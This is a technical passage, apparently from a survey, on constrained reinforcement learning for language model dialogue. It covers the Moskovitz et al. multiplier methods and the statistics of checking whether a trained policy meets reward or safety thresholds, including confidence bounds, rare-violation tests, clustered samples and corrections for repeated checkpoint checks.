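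### Floors, ceilings and targets

Moskovitz and colleagues turned the two proxy points into constraints in three ways. In the methods' names, $\mu$ stands for the multipliers on inequality constraints and $\xi$ for the multipliers on equality constraints.

| Method | What it maximises | METEOR | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model (negative KL) | at least 0.23 | at least 0.48 |
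| All-PPO | A weighted sum of METEOR and intent | at most 0.23 | at most 0.48 |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model (negative KL) | equal to 0.23 | equal to 0.48 |

In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, only the thresholds move the policy away from the starting model, because the objective is to stay close to it. In All-PPO, the objective raises both scores and the constraints limit how high they go. The conference version of the paper also limits KL in All-PPO, but the preprint's summary of the method doesn't include this limit.

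In μ-PPO, the squashed multipliers give each reward a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the KL objective gets the rest of a fixed total:

$$w_{\text{KL}} = 2 - w_{\text{METEOR}} - w_{\text{intent}}.$$

If both scores are far below their floors for long enough, both weights approach 1 and the KL objective gets almost no weight. If both stay above their floors, the weights fall towards 0 and training pulls the policy back towards the starting model. In ξ-PPO, the weights can range from −1 to 1, so a METEOR score above its target can get a negative weight. Training then lowers the score, whereas μ-PPO can only stop raising it.

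For comparison, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two models with fixed weights on the rewards instead of multipliers. One was ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The other, PPO-SAT, penalised the squared distance between each reward and its threshold. They chose the weights for each model from 10 preliminary runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points.

PPO-SAT has a flaw that the paper doesn't discuss. Its pseudocode applies the penalty to individual rewards rather than to their average. The intent score of a single reply is either 0 or 1, so with a threshold of 0.48, the penalty is $(1 - 0.48)^2 \approx 0.27$ for a match and $(0 - 0.48)^2 \approx 0.23$ for a mismatch. A policy that never matched the intent would therefore have a lower average penalty (0.23) than one that met the threshold by matching it exactly 48% of the time (0.25). This makes PPO-SAT a poor test of whether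 a developer can hit targets without multipliers.

### Misjudged compliance during training

The multiplier updates need an estimate of each margin. Moskovitz and colleagues found that value estimates, the obvious choice because PPO already uses them, were unreliable early in training. These estimates come from a network trained alongside the policy, which predicts how much reward is still to come given the text so far.

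Suppose the policy's replies average a METEOR score of 0.18, but the network predicts 0.26. With a floor of 0.23, the true margin is −0.05 and the estimated margin is +0.03. The weight on METEOR then falls when it should rise. In the experiment, such errors led to wrong weights and slower learning.

Discounting can cause a further error, even if the network is perfect. The runs used a discount factor of 0.99 per token, and the policy receives the METEOR score only when the reply is finished. At the first token of a 20-token reply, an accurate network would predict the final score multiplied by $0.99^{19} \approx 0.83$. A policy that averaged exactly 0.23 would seem to average 0.19 and fail the check.

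Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the value estimates with observed rewards-to-go, the sum of the rewards that a reply received from a given token onwards. This removes both the network's error and the discounting. Individual scores vary much more than predictions do, so the estimate of the margin is noisier, but its errors don't all point in the same direction. The extra noise is usually worth accepting when deciding whether a policy meets a threshold.

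The multipliers also reacted too slowly. Many optimizers use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one. Moskovitz and colleagues found that high momentum kept the multipliers high for too long after the policy met a constraint, and low for too long after a new violation. They settled on a momentum of 0.1.

Momentum of 0.9 is a common setting elsewhere, but it would delay the multiplier's response when a margin changes sign. Suppose a margin has been −0.05 for a long time and then changes to +0.05. With momentum of 0.9, the push accumulated before the change is ten times the latest violation, so the multiplier keeps rising for six more updates before it starts to fall. With momentum of 0.1, it falls at the first update after the change.

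### What the plots showed

The published check consists of two plots, one for intent and one for METEOR. Each shows the average score of the μ-PPO, All-PPO and ξ-PPO runs over the 128,000 steps, with a dashed line at the threshold. The caption says the constraints "are satisfied", but the main text says μ-PPO and ξ-PPO satisfied them only approximately.

μ-PPO reached both floors, but its intent score then kept rising past 0.48. This doesn't violate a floor. But Moskovitz and colleagues had put the floor at the proxy point because they wanted the score to stop there, so the policy met its formal constraint and still missed the purpose of the threshold. They had foreseen this risk: once a policy meets a floor, training stops pushing that score up, but work on the other reward can still carry it higher. They suggest that the drift may explain why μ-PPO's final evaluation score was slightly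 lower than ξ-PPO's.

All-PPO stayed below both ceilings. This is weak evidence that the constraints worked, because μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had to raise both scores to reach the same thresholds, so the starting model must already have been below them and would have passed without further training. The plots also omit All-PPO's third constraint, a limit on KL.

All-PPO scored lower in evaluation than the other two constrained methods, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They call its objective paradoxical because it maximises the same scores that its constraints hold down. In the single runs they show as examples, All-PPO's multipliers and scores swing more than those of the other methods. ξ-PPO's METEOR multiplier also oscillates, but with long stable periods.

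ξ-PPO came close to both targets and had the best evaluation score at the end of training. This is the most convincing of the three results, because a score could have missed its target in either direction and the starting model would have failed.

Still, the check relies on looking at curves. Moskovitz and colleagues don't say how close a score must be to its target to count as meeting it. They don't count violations or report a statistical test or a margin for the final policies. They also don't say from which step the constraints had to hold. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO both started below the thresholds, so "satisfied" can only describe the later part of their training.

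Averaging over seeds is a bigger problem, because a developer releases one policy, not the average of five. Suppose four runs finish with an intent score of 0.50 and the fifth finishes with 0.42. Their average is 0.484, just above the floor of 0.48, although one policy in five clearly violates it. The shading around the curves does little to reveal this because it shows the standard error, which describes the uncertainty in the average. The standard error would be 0.016 here, so the band's lower edge would be 0.468, well above the failing run. Scoring a limited number of replies in each run adds further uncertainty.

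An average over seeds had already proved misleading in a simulated walking task. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over seeds, but in a single run the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

Moskovitz and colleagues also don't say whether the dialogue curves come from training, validation or test data, though they give the sizes of all three sets. Validation data is a reasonable guess, because the experiment used a library from Ramamurthy and colleagues, who plotted validation curves for one of their own tasks. If the curves come from training prompts, they show only that the policy met the thresholds on the data used to update the multipliers.

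### Moving the thresholds

A policy can meet a threshold that was set at the wrong value. To test their choice of values, Moskovitz and colleagues also trained ξ-PPO with thresholds 10% lower and 10% higher. Based on the listed values, those thresholds are about 0.21 and 0.25 for METEOR, and 0.43 and 0.53 for intent.

With the lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. The policy reached its targets sooner, and training then kept it close to the starting model. With the higher thresholds, training disregarded the KL objective and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, which also lowered the evaluation score. While both scores remain below their targets, both reward weights move towards 1, so the weight on the KL objective moves towards $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$ and the method reverts to the unconstrained training it was meant to replace.

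Thresholds from the joint surface also gave better evaluation scores than the separately estimated ones. This supports fitting the rewards together, at least for two correlated rewards. But both comparisons rely on the same evaluation score used to find the thresholds. They show that the fitted peak was roughly right for that score, but not whether people would prefer the replies or which of the two thresholds matters more.

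The 10% test gives some guidance on the missing tolerance. If moving the targets by 10% makes the policy noticeably worse, being off by 10% probably matters too. A 5% tolerance would accept METEOR scores from about 0.22 to 0.24 and intent scores from about 0.46 to 0.50.

Moskovitz and colleagues also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each. ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO and mostly stayed on target, but one of its runs became unstable after about twice the normal training time. That run's METEOR score fell below the threshold, and its evaluation score also dropped. A check that ended at 128,000 steps would have missed these drops.

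### Searching for thresholds in a single run

Finding the proxy points took ten runs before constrained training could begin. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find good thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps, using the Nelder–Mead search procedure. They call this method NM-PPO.

With two thresholds, Nelder–Mead keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle on a plot of METEOR against intent. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each pair, and the algorithm measures the evaluation score once the policy reaches that pair. The search then reflects the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two. Depending on the new pair's score, the search goes further in that direction, pulls back, or shrinks the triangle around the best pair.

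This makes checking the thresholds part of the algorithm, since it must detect when the policy has reached a pair. Some pairs were practically unreachable, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Without a time limit, the policy often spent most of the run trying to reach them. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore started the search near the scores of the untrained policy and limited each pair to an eighth of the run, or 32,000 steps.

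If time ran out before the policy met a pair of thresholds, the algorithm measured the policy's evaluation score anyway. This lets the search continue, but the score recorded for that pair comes from a policy that never met it. The algorithm also reused an earlier evaluation score if a new pair was within 5% of one already reached. That tolerance applies only to treating two pairs as the same, and the paper gives no equivalent for the plotted check.

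NM-PPO achieved strong evaluation scores with far less training than the other methods, counting their preliminary runs. Ten preliminary runs of 128,000 steps total 1.28 million steps, five times the length of the NM-PPO run. The search did not always find the best thresholds. One example run ended at a local peak of the fitted surface, while another found the highest peak. The search could also pass through a region of good policies without detecting it, because it measured quality only when it reached a threshold pair. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of reachable pairs was small, so one of the starting pairs may already have been reasonable.

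They also tested the search with BLEU as a third reward. NM-PPO again beat PPO with a third of the total training steps, in a comparison with three seeds. BLEU is one of the six metrics in their evaluation score, so unless they changed the score for this test, both methods were training directly on part of the measure used to judge them.

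## How precisely one batch shows whether a threshold is met

A score just above its threshold is an average over a limited number of responses, and another batch would give a different average. *evalci* (2026), which presents a library for comparing evaluations, notes that repeating an evaluation on one model can shift its score by more than the published difference between two rival models. The measured margin between a score and its threshold is therefore an estimate that needs an error bar.

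The simplest check draws $n$ prompts at random from the mix of prompts the threshold is meant to cover, samples one response to each, and averages the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. For a floor $b$, the estimated margin is $\hat m = \bar s - b$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between $\bar s$ and the policy's expected score:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar s)^2}.$$

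If every score is 0 or 1, the standard error is almost exactly $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$. Miller notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used this formula for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide. For example, if all 64 responses in a batch received a compliance grade of 0.8, the formula would give a standard error of 0.05 even though the grades don't vary.

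With a large enough batch, the true margin is above $\hat m - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$ in about 95% of repeated checks, and below $\hat m + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$ equally often. These one-sided bounds give three possible outcomes:

- The check shows that the policy complies if $\hat m - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \ge 0$.
- It shows that the policy violates the constraint if $\hat m + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < 0$.
- Otherwise the result is undecided.

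A policy that violates the constraint then has at most about a 5% chance of passing. A result can be undecided because the batch is too small, even when the policy isn't borderline.

### A floor of 0.48

Moskovitz and colleagues set a floor of 0.48 on the intent match rate, the point where more matching stopped improving their evaluation score. A single training update typically uses a batch of 64 examples, while DailyDialog's validation set has about 3,000.

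| Responses | Standard error | Shows violation | Undecided | Shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.062 | 24 matches or fewer (37.5%) | 25 to 37 | 38 or more (59.4%) |
| 3,000 | 0.009 | 1,395 matches or fewer (46.5%) | 1,396 to 1,485 | 1,486 or more (49.5%) |

Moskovitz and colleagues found that moving the thresholds by 10% made the policy worse. For the intent threshold of 0.48, a 10% change is 0.048, which is less than one standard error with 64 responses and more than five with 3,000. If half of the responses match on intent, a batch of 64 is too small to show whether the policy meets a threshold of 0.432, 0.48 or 0.528. A batch of 3,000 shows clearly that the policy meets the first two and misses the third.

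A developer can work out the batch size in advance. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models, and the version for one policy and a fixed threshold is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{m^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score and $m$ is the true margin. The 0.84 gives the check an 80% chance of showing compliance. For a match rate near one half, a margin of 0.048 needs about 670 responses and a margin of 0.024 about 2,700. Halving the margin quadruples the batch.

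Constrained training tends to leave policies close to their thresholds, because the multiplier on the constraint falls once a policy complies. In the gridworld of Girgis and colleagues, for example, the violation rates rose towards their 1% limits during training, as the method intends. This makes compliance hard to check, because a policy exactly on its threshold has about a 90% chance of an undecided result, however many responses the developer samples.

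One practical way to allow for this imprecision is to train against a stricter threshold than the one to be checked. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) do this for a ceiling $\tau$ on expected cost in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train under the constraint $\bar C + K S \le \tau$, where $\bar C$ and $S$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the cost. The factor $K$ is larger when the training batch or the set reserved for the final check is smaller, so training requires a larger margin below $\tau$ when the check will be less precise.

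Targets need a different rule, because no batch can show that a score is exactly 0.48. With a tolerance of 5%, both bounds must lie between 0.456 and 0.504. A batch of 64 responses cannot meet this rule, because each bound is about 0.10 from the observed average. A batch of 3,000 meets it if the observed average is between about 0.471 and 0.489.

Some thresholds are set relative to another model's score, as in *Constraint-Rectified Training*, so they have sampling error too. Miller recommends scoring both models on the same prompts and calculating the standard error from the differences. If the two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the difference has the same standard error as each score. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error 1.4 times as large.

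### Rare violations

A limit on violations is harder to check because most responses carry little information. If a policy violates a rule at rate $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses contain no violation is $(1-p)^n$. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a clean batch must have less than a 5% chance of occurring at a rate of 1%:

$$0.99^{298} = 0.0500, \qquad 0.99^{299} = 0.0495.$$

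The first value is just over 0.05, so the check needs 299 responses without a violation. A batch of $n$ responses with no violations shows that the rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this bound to a system that eventually produced error-free output in all 604 test cases, which shows only that its failure rate is below about 0.5%.

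Smaller batches can easily mislead. At a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, 100 responses contain no violation 13% of the time. Requiring 299 clean responses also rejects many good policies. A policy with a rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A larger batch can allow for some violations. At most one violation in 473 responses also shows a rate below 1%, as do at most five in 1,049. The policy with a 0.5% rate would pass the 1,049-response test about 57% of the time. The developer has to choose the rule before looking at the responses.

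Training batches are often far too small to show whether a policy meets its threshold. Girgis and colleagues set a 1% limit on violation rates and estimate the rates from 64 episodes per gridworld update. One violation in 64 is already 1.6%, so the estimate can fall below the limit only if the batch has no violations. If the episodes were independent, this would happen 53% of the time for a policy exactly at the limit and 27% of the time for a policy at twice the limit. Even a batch with no violations shows only that the rate is below 4.6%, at 95% confidence. This noise is tolerable when updating the multiplier, which adds up the estimates from thousands of updates, but not when judging compliance from one batch.

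### Choosing a confidence bound

The factor 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which describes the average of many independent scores well but can fail for small batches or rare events. Student's t replaces it with a slightly larger number, to allow for having estimated the spread from the same batch. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the observed spread and uses only the range of possible costs, from $c_{\min}$ to $c_{\max}$. For a ceiling on expected cost, the two upper bounds are

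$$U_t = \bar C + t_{0.95,\,n-1}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt n}, \qquad U_H = \bar C + (c_{\max} - c_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

Pass/fail costs also have an exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson. If $x$ of $n$ responses are violations, it is the rate $p$ at which a count of $x$ or lower would occur 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} = 0.05.$$

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided version, which divides the permitted error between an upper and a lower bound. A check against a ceiling needs only the upper one. Here are the 95% upper bounds for three invented batches of 300 independent responses:

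| Bound | Condition | No violations | 3 violations | 144 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Average is close to normal, spread well estimated | 0% | 1.9% | 52.7% |
| Student's t | Average is close to normal | 0% | 1.9% | 52.8% |
| Hoeffding | Costs have known limits | 7.1% | 8.1% | 55.1% |
| Exact binomial | Every cost is 0 or 1 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 52.9% |

The choice of bound determines the result when violations are rare, but hardly matters when the violation rate is near 50%, apart from Hoeffding's extra width. With no violations, the observed spread is zero, so the normal and t bounds are also zero and the policy would pass under any limit. Hoeffding's bound is valid here but too wide to be useful.

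Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several intervals on simulated evaluations where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an improved approximation for proportions, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, uses Wilson intervals and reports an upper limit of 2.1% for an observed failure rate of 0.0%.

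Their advice suits comparing models, but the exact bound is safer for checking a limit on rare harm. A one-sided Wilson bound falls below 1% after only 268 clean responses. A policy with a true rate of 1% would produce such a batch 6.8% of the time, more often than the permitted 5%. The exact bound requires 31 more clean responses and keeps this error rate below 5%.

The exact bound isn't available for learned costs, which can be badly skewed. Suppose 98% of a policy's responses cost −1 and the other 2% cost +60. The expected cost is +0.22, which violates a ceiling of 0. There is a 13% chance that a batch of 100 contains none of the costly responses. Every observed cost is then −1, so the normal and t bounds are both −1 and the policy appears certain to meet the ceiling.

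Hoeffding's inequality would prevent this error, but it gives a much looser bound. With 4,000 responses, a standard deviation of 5 and costs between −20 and 20, the 95% t bound is 0.13 above the average, and Hoeffding's bound is 0.77 above it. Hoeffding's inequality also requires costs with fixed limits, which a cost model's output usually lacks, so the developer would have to clip the output first. An easier safeguard is to also count the costs above zero and apply the exact bound to that count.

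Chittepu and colleagues use Student's t to decide whether to release a policy. They set aside 4,000 prompts, calculate a 90% upper bound on expected cost, and return the trained policy only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". This rule rejects both policies that clearly violate the limit and those whose result is undecided, which makes sense when the developer can fall back on an earlier model. Their proof that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy at most 10% of the time assumes that the average cost is normally distributed. With 4,000 prompts, that assumption is usually reasonable unless a few very harmful responses dominate the average.

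Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times with a small model, and report a failure rate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0. That standard deviation wrongly implies there is no uncertainty, as the normal approximation does when no failures are observed. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just within the promised 10%. But the runs used resampled versions of the same data. Every candidate policy also passed, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe policy, which is its purpose. They also train their cost model on comparisons alone, so its zero point is arbitrary, and no confidence bound on the average cost can fix that.

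### Several responses to the same prompt

All of these bounds need independent responses. Many training methods instead sample a group of responses to each prompt, and responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Let $x$ be the expected score on a randomly chosen prompt and $\sigma_x^2$ the variance of a single response's score around it. With $q$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, Miller's formula for the variance of the average is

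$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{q}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_x^2]}{K}\right).$$

More responses per prompt reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the score is pass/fail and success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, so $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_x^2] = 1/6$. Going from one response per prompt to two cuts the variance by a third, and an unlimited number would cut it by only two-thirds.

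The effect is larger when the total number of responses is fixed. In this example, 64 prompts with one response each give a standard error of 0.0625. Eight prompts with eight responses each, the layout of Girgis and colleagues' gridworld batches, give 0.114. The simple formula would report about 0.06 for both. The ratio of the true variance to the simple one is the design effect,

$$1 + (K-1)\rho,$$

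where $\rho$ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. Here $\rho$ is 1/3 and the design effect is 3.3, so the 64 responses are worth about 19 independent ones.

Prompts can be related too. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this with maths problems generated from templates. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when they came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a test that asks many questions about each passage. The correct standard error there was about three times the simple one.

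If there are enough prompts, the developer can easily fix this by averaging the scores within each prompt and treating those averages as the sample. If prompts share a template or a passage, the developer averages within each template or passage instead. This method also becomes unreliable when there are only a few groups. In Qiu's 10-template test, intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time. Estimating $\rho$ from other problems and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, about 2.8, raised that rate to 93%.

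Qiu suggests estimating $\rho$ from evaluations of earlier models, which would suit a training run with many saved iterates. But $\rho$ depends on the model as well as the prompts, and Qiu's experiments don't show that an estimate for one model works for another. Training changes the policy, so an old value of $\rho$ can help plan the next check but can't replace sampling more prompts.

Correlation matters even more for rare violations. Hundreds of clean responses to one prompt don't show how often violations occur on other prompts. *REIN* (2026) applies the clean-batch formula to a single question. If none of 16 sampled answers is correct, the chance that the model answers that question correctly is at most 13.4%, at 90% confidence. For a claim about the violation rate over all prompts, the 299 responses must each come from a separately drawn prompt.

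### Old responses and different decoding settings

An estimate can be precise but describe the wrong policy, because training methods often make several updates from one batch to save computation. Girgis and colleagues make two policy updates per batch in their driving experiments, so the second uses trajectories collected before the first. The standard error doesn't include the difference between the old and updated policies.

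Chittepu and colleagues use costs from further back in training. Each processor keeps a queue of its 256 most recent costs and adds 32 at each update, so the queue spans eight updates and its average entry is 3.5 updates old. If the expected cost is rising by 0.1 per update, the queue's average is 0.35 too low. By comparison, if costs have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the mean of the 1,024 costs on all four processors is only about 0.16. A longer queue would reduce the standard error but increase the lag. Old costs are harmless when the true cost is falling, since they make the policy look worse than it is, but they can hide a new violation. The final check therefore needs new responses from the finished policy, which Chittepu and colleagues use in their own safety test.

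Decoding settings can also change the policy. The main one is temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, the model samples each token with its predicted probability. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt and found no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

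Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make a check less noisy. In one example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions. Its expected score is 0.67 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, it correctly answers every question where that chance was above one half, so its score rises to 0.75. If the floor is 0.7, the model passes the check at temperature 0 but violates the constraint when users sample from it at 1. The variance in expected score between questions also grows about fivefold, so the check may not become more precise.

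*LatentMD* uses temperature 0, so its error bars include variation from the choice of prompts but not variation between responses to the same prompt. That is fine for a model that will run at temperature 0. In general, the check should use the same temperature, length limit and system prompt as the released model.

### Averages over training seeds

As the five-run example for the dialogue experiment showed, a mean over training seeds can meet a floor that one of the runs misses. With more seeds, the standard-error band around the mean narrows, and the failing runs become even harder to see.

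Suppose the final intent scores of a method's runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If the floor is 0.48, about 25% of runs violate the constraint. With five runs, the standard error of the mean is 0.013, so a band of one standard error either side of the mean typically goes from 0.487 to 0.513, which is entirely above the floor. With 20 runs, the band typically narrows to between 0.493 and 0.507, which makes the plot look more convincing even though about 25% of runs still violate the constraint.

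A standard deviation band would reach down to 0.47 and show the problem. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces an author checklist under which researchers should state which of the two an error bar shows and which source of variation it covers. The source matters because the spread between runs also includes the sampling error of each run's score. If a developer scores each run on 64 responses, that error alone is about 0.06, twice the real spread in this example, so some runs will be misjudged as meeting or missing the threshold.

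Publishing a margin and a confidence bound for every run avoids both problems. It also shows how little a few seeds can establish about a training method. If all five runs comply, the clean-batch formula shows only that, at 95% confidence, fewer than 45% of future runs would violate the constraint. A developer who wants to release one of the five needs enough new responses from that policy to test it, but doesn't need to know the violation rate across runs.

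## Repeated checks, checkpoint selection and held-out tests

A check with a 5% error rate has that rate only if the developer runs it once, on one policy. But a developer can check every checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) and stop when one passes, which gives each violating checkpoint they check its own chance of a false pass. Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, certify models during training and warn that a check with a fixed error rate is not valid when repeated at many checkpoints without a correction.

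If $K$ independent checks each pass a violating policy with probability $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^K.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 64% for 20 checks and 99.4% for 100. The table applies the formula to a 1% limit on violations, where each check requires 299 clean responses.

| True violation rate | Chance of passing one check | Chance that at least one of 100 checks passes |
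|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| 1.5% | 1.1% | 67% |
| 2.0% | 0.2% | 21% |
| 3.0% | 0.01% | 1% |

So repeated checking mostly lets through policies that violate the limit slightly, although even a policy at twice the limit has a one in five chance of passing. These figures assume new prompts for every check. If a developer reuses prompts, neighbouring checkpoints tend to pass or fail together, so the chance of a false pass is lower than the formula gives, but it can still be far above 5%.

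### Choosing the checkpoint that looked best

Developers usually compare several checkpoints and keep the best rather than releasing the first that passes. This causes a related error, which statisticians call the winner's curse. As *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on approving updates to medical models, explains, a validation score is unbiased for a model fixed in advance, but the chosen model's score is the highest of many noisy scores, so on average it exceeds what the model would achieve on new data.

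Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true intent match rate of 0.46, below the floor of 0.48 from the dialogue experiment, and the developer scores each on 300 new replies. The standard error is 0.029. The highest of 100 independent normal errors is 2.5 standard errors on average, so the best checkpoint will typically score about 0.53. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is then 0.485, so it appears to comply. With ten checkpoints, the best would typically score 0.50.

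In real runs the effect is usually smaller, because the candidates are tested on the same questions and so share much of their chance error. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the effect in automated searches for machine learning models. Across 58 datasets, it compared the highest test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that did best on separate validation data. The average gap grew from 0.11 percentage points with two candidates to 0.27 with 80. A standard bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ for $K$ candidates with noise $\sigma$, gave 1.30 points, about five times the measured gap. But few of the searches reached 80 candidates, so the 0.27 figure is partly an average over shorter searches.

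Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran the most direct test on language models. They took 75 fine-tuning runs, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints, and split the test questions in half. They used one half to pick each run's most accurate checkpoint, which beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions. On the other half, it beat the final checkpoint by 0.05 points (95% interval −0.22 to +0.34), so almost all of the apparent gain came from scoring checkpoints on the same questions used to pick them.

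More validation data improved checkpoint selection, but the selected checkpoints were not clearly better than the final ones. In 60 runs on maths problems, selecting by accuracy on about 310 examples instead of 32 raised accuracy on new questions by 0.32 points. The selected checkpoint beat the final one by only 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. In 12 further runs on common-sense questions, using 1,024 examples instead of 32 raised accuracy by 0.87 points, but the advantage over the final checkpoint was again too small to distinguish from zero.

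These results support releasing the last checkpoint, which avoids selection. They may not carry over to constrained reinforcement learning, though, because the runs of Chang and colleagues had no constraints, and a typical run's best and worst checkpoints were only 3.5 points apart. When the cost oscillates around its limit, as in the robot tasks of Stooke and colleagues, the last checkpoint may be over the limit, and choosing another could matter much more.

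Selection is riskier still when the developer checks one score and maximises another. Suppose that 90 of 100 checkpoints are comfortably below a cost ceiling and ten slightly exceed it. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of passing the check, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so the violating checkpoints will tend to have the highest rewards. If any of them pass by luck, a developer who releases the highest-reward passing checkpoint will therefore tend to release one of them.

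A developer can correct the winner's score instead of collecting new data. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) construct intervals for the best-looking candidate that are valid no matter how the candidates' errors depend on one another. The correction adapts to the amount of selection bias. *BRIDGE* also mentions nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection on different splits of the data. But this estimates how well the selection procedure performs, and a developer about to release a particular policy needs to know how well that policy performs.

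### Splitting the error rate

The simplest remedy for repeated checks is to make each one stricter. Give check $k$ an error rate $\alpha_k$ and choose the rates so that they add up to no more than the total $\alpha$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

$$\Pr(\text{any violating policy passes}) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \alpha.$$

This is the Bonferroni correction. It doesn't require the checks to be independent of one another, as long as each is valid on its own. With an equal split over $K$ checks, a clean batch shows that the violation rate is below a limit $b$ if it contains at least

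$$n = \frac{\ln(\alpha/K)}{\ln(1-b)}$$

responses. For a total error rate of 5% and a limit of 1%, this gives:

| Planned checks | Error rate per check | Clean responses needed per check | Factor replacing 1.645 in the normal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 1.645 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 528 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 757 | 3.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 986 | 3.89 |

The requirement grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of checks. Using the exact formula for independent checks would reduce the 757 only to 754. For the intent floor of 0.48, a developer who plans one check needs about 670 replies to have an 80% chance of confirming a margin of 0.048. A developer who plans 100 checks needs about 1,850 replies for each.

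The larger drawback of requiring 757 clean responses instead of 299 is that it rejects more good policies. A policy that violates the rule 0.5% of the time, half the limit, produces 299 clean responses 22% of the time but 757 clean responses only 2% of the time. In practice, the developer would need still larger batches that allow a few violations. Even 100 batches of 757 come to 75,700 responses, so it is better to check less often.

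An equal split isn't compulsory. Russo and colleagues suggest saving more of the error rate for later checkpoints, which are usually better:

$$\alpha_k = \alpha\,\frac{(\gamma-1)\,\gamma^{k-1}}{\gamma^{K}-1}, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

With $\gamma = 1.1$ and 100 checks, the last check needs 537 clean responses instead of 757, while the first needs 1,476. If the developer doesn't know how many checks there will be, they can use $\alpha_k = 6\alpha/(\pi^2k^2)$ for check $k$, which never adds up to more than $\alpha$ however long training continues. The first check then needs 348 clean responses and the hundredth needs 1,265. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) use a split of this kind for a model that keeps learning after deployment. The developer has to fix any of these splits before seeing the results it applies to.

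### Certifying checkpoints one at a time

Russo and colleagues combine a split error rate with a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their models learn which experiments to run, but the test uses only pass/fail results, so it suits any indicator constraint. At each checkpoint they freeze the model, draw a new batch of tasks and record which ones the model gets right. They try to rule out $p \le q$, where $p$ is the true success rate and $q$ is the rate it must exceed.

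The test resembles a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. For some rate $r$ above $q$, each success multiplies the stake by $r/q$ and each failure multiplies it by $(1-r)/(1-q)$. The expected multiplier is

$$p\,\frac{r}{q} + (1-p)\,\frac{1-r}{1-q} = 1 + \frac{(p-q)(r-q)}{q(1-q)},$$

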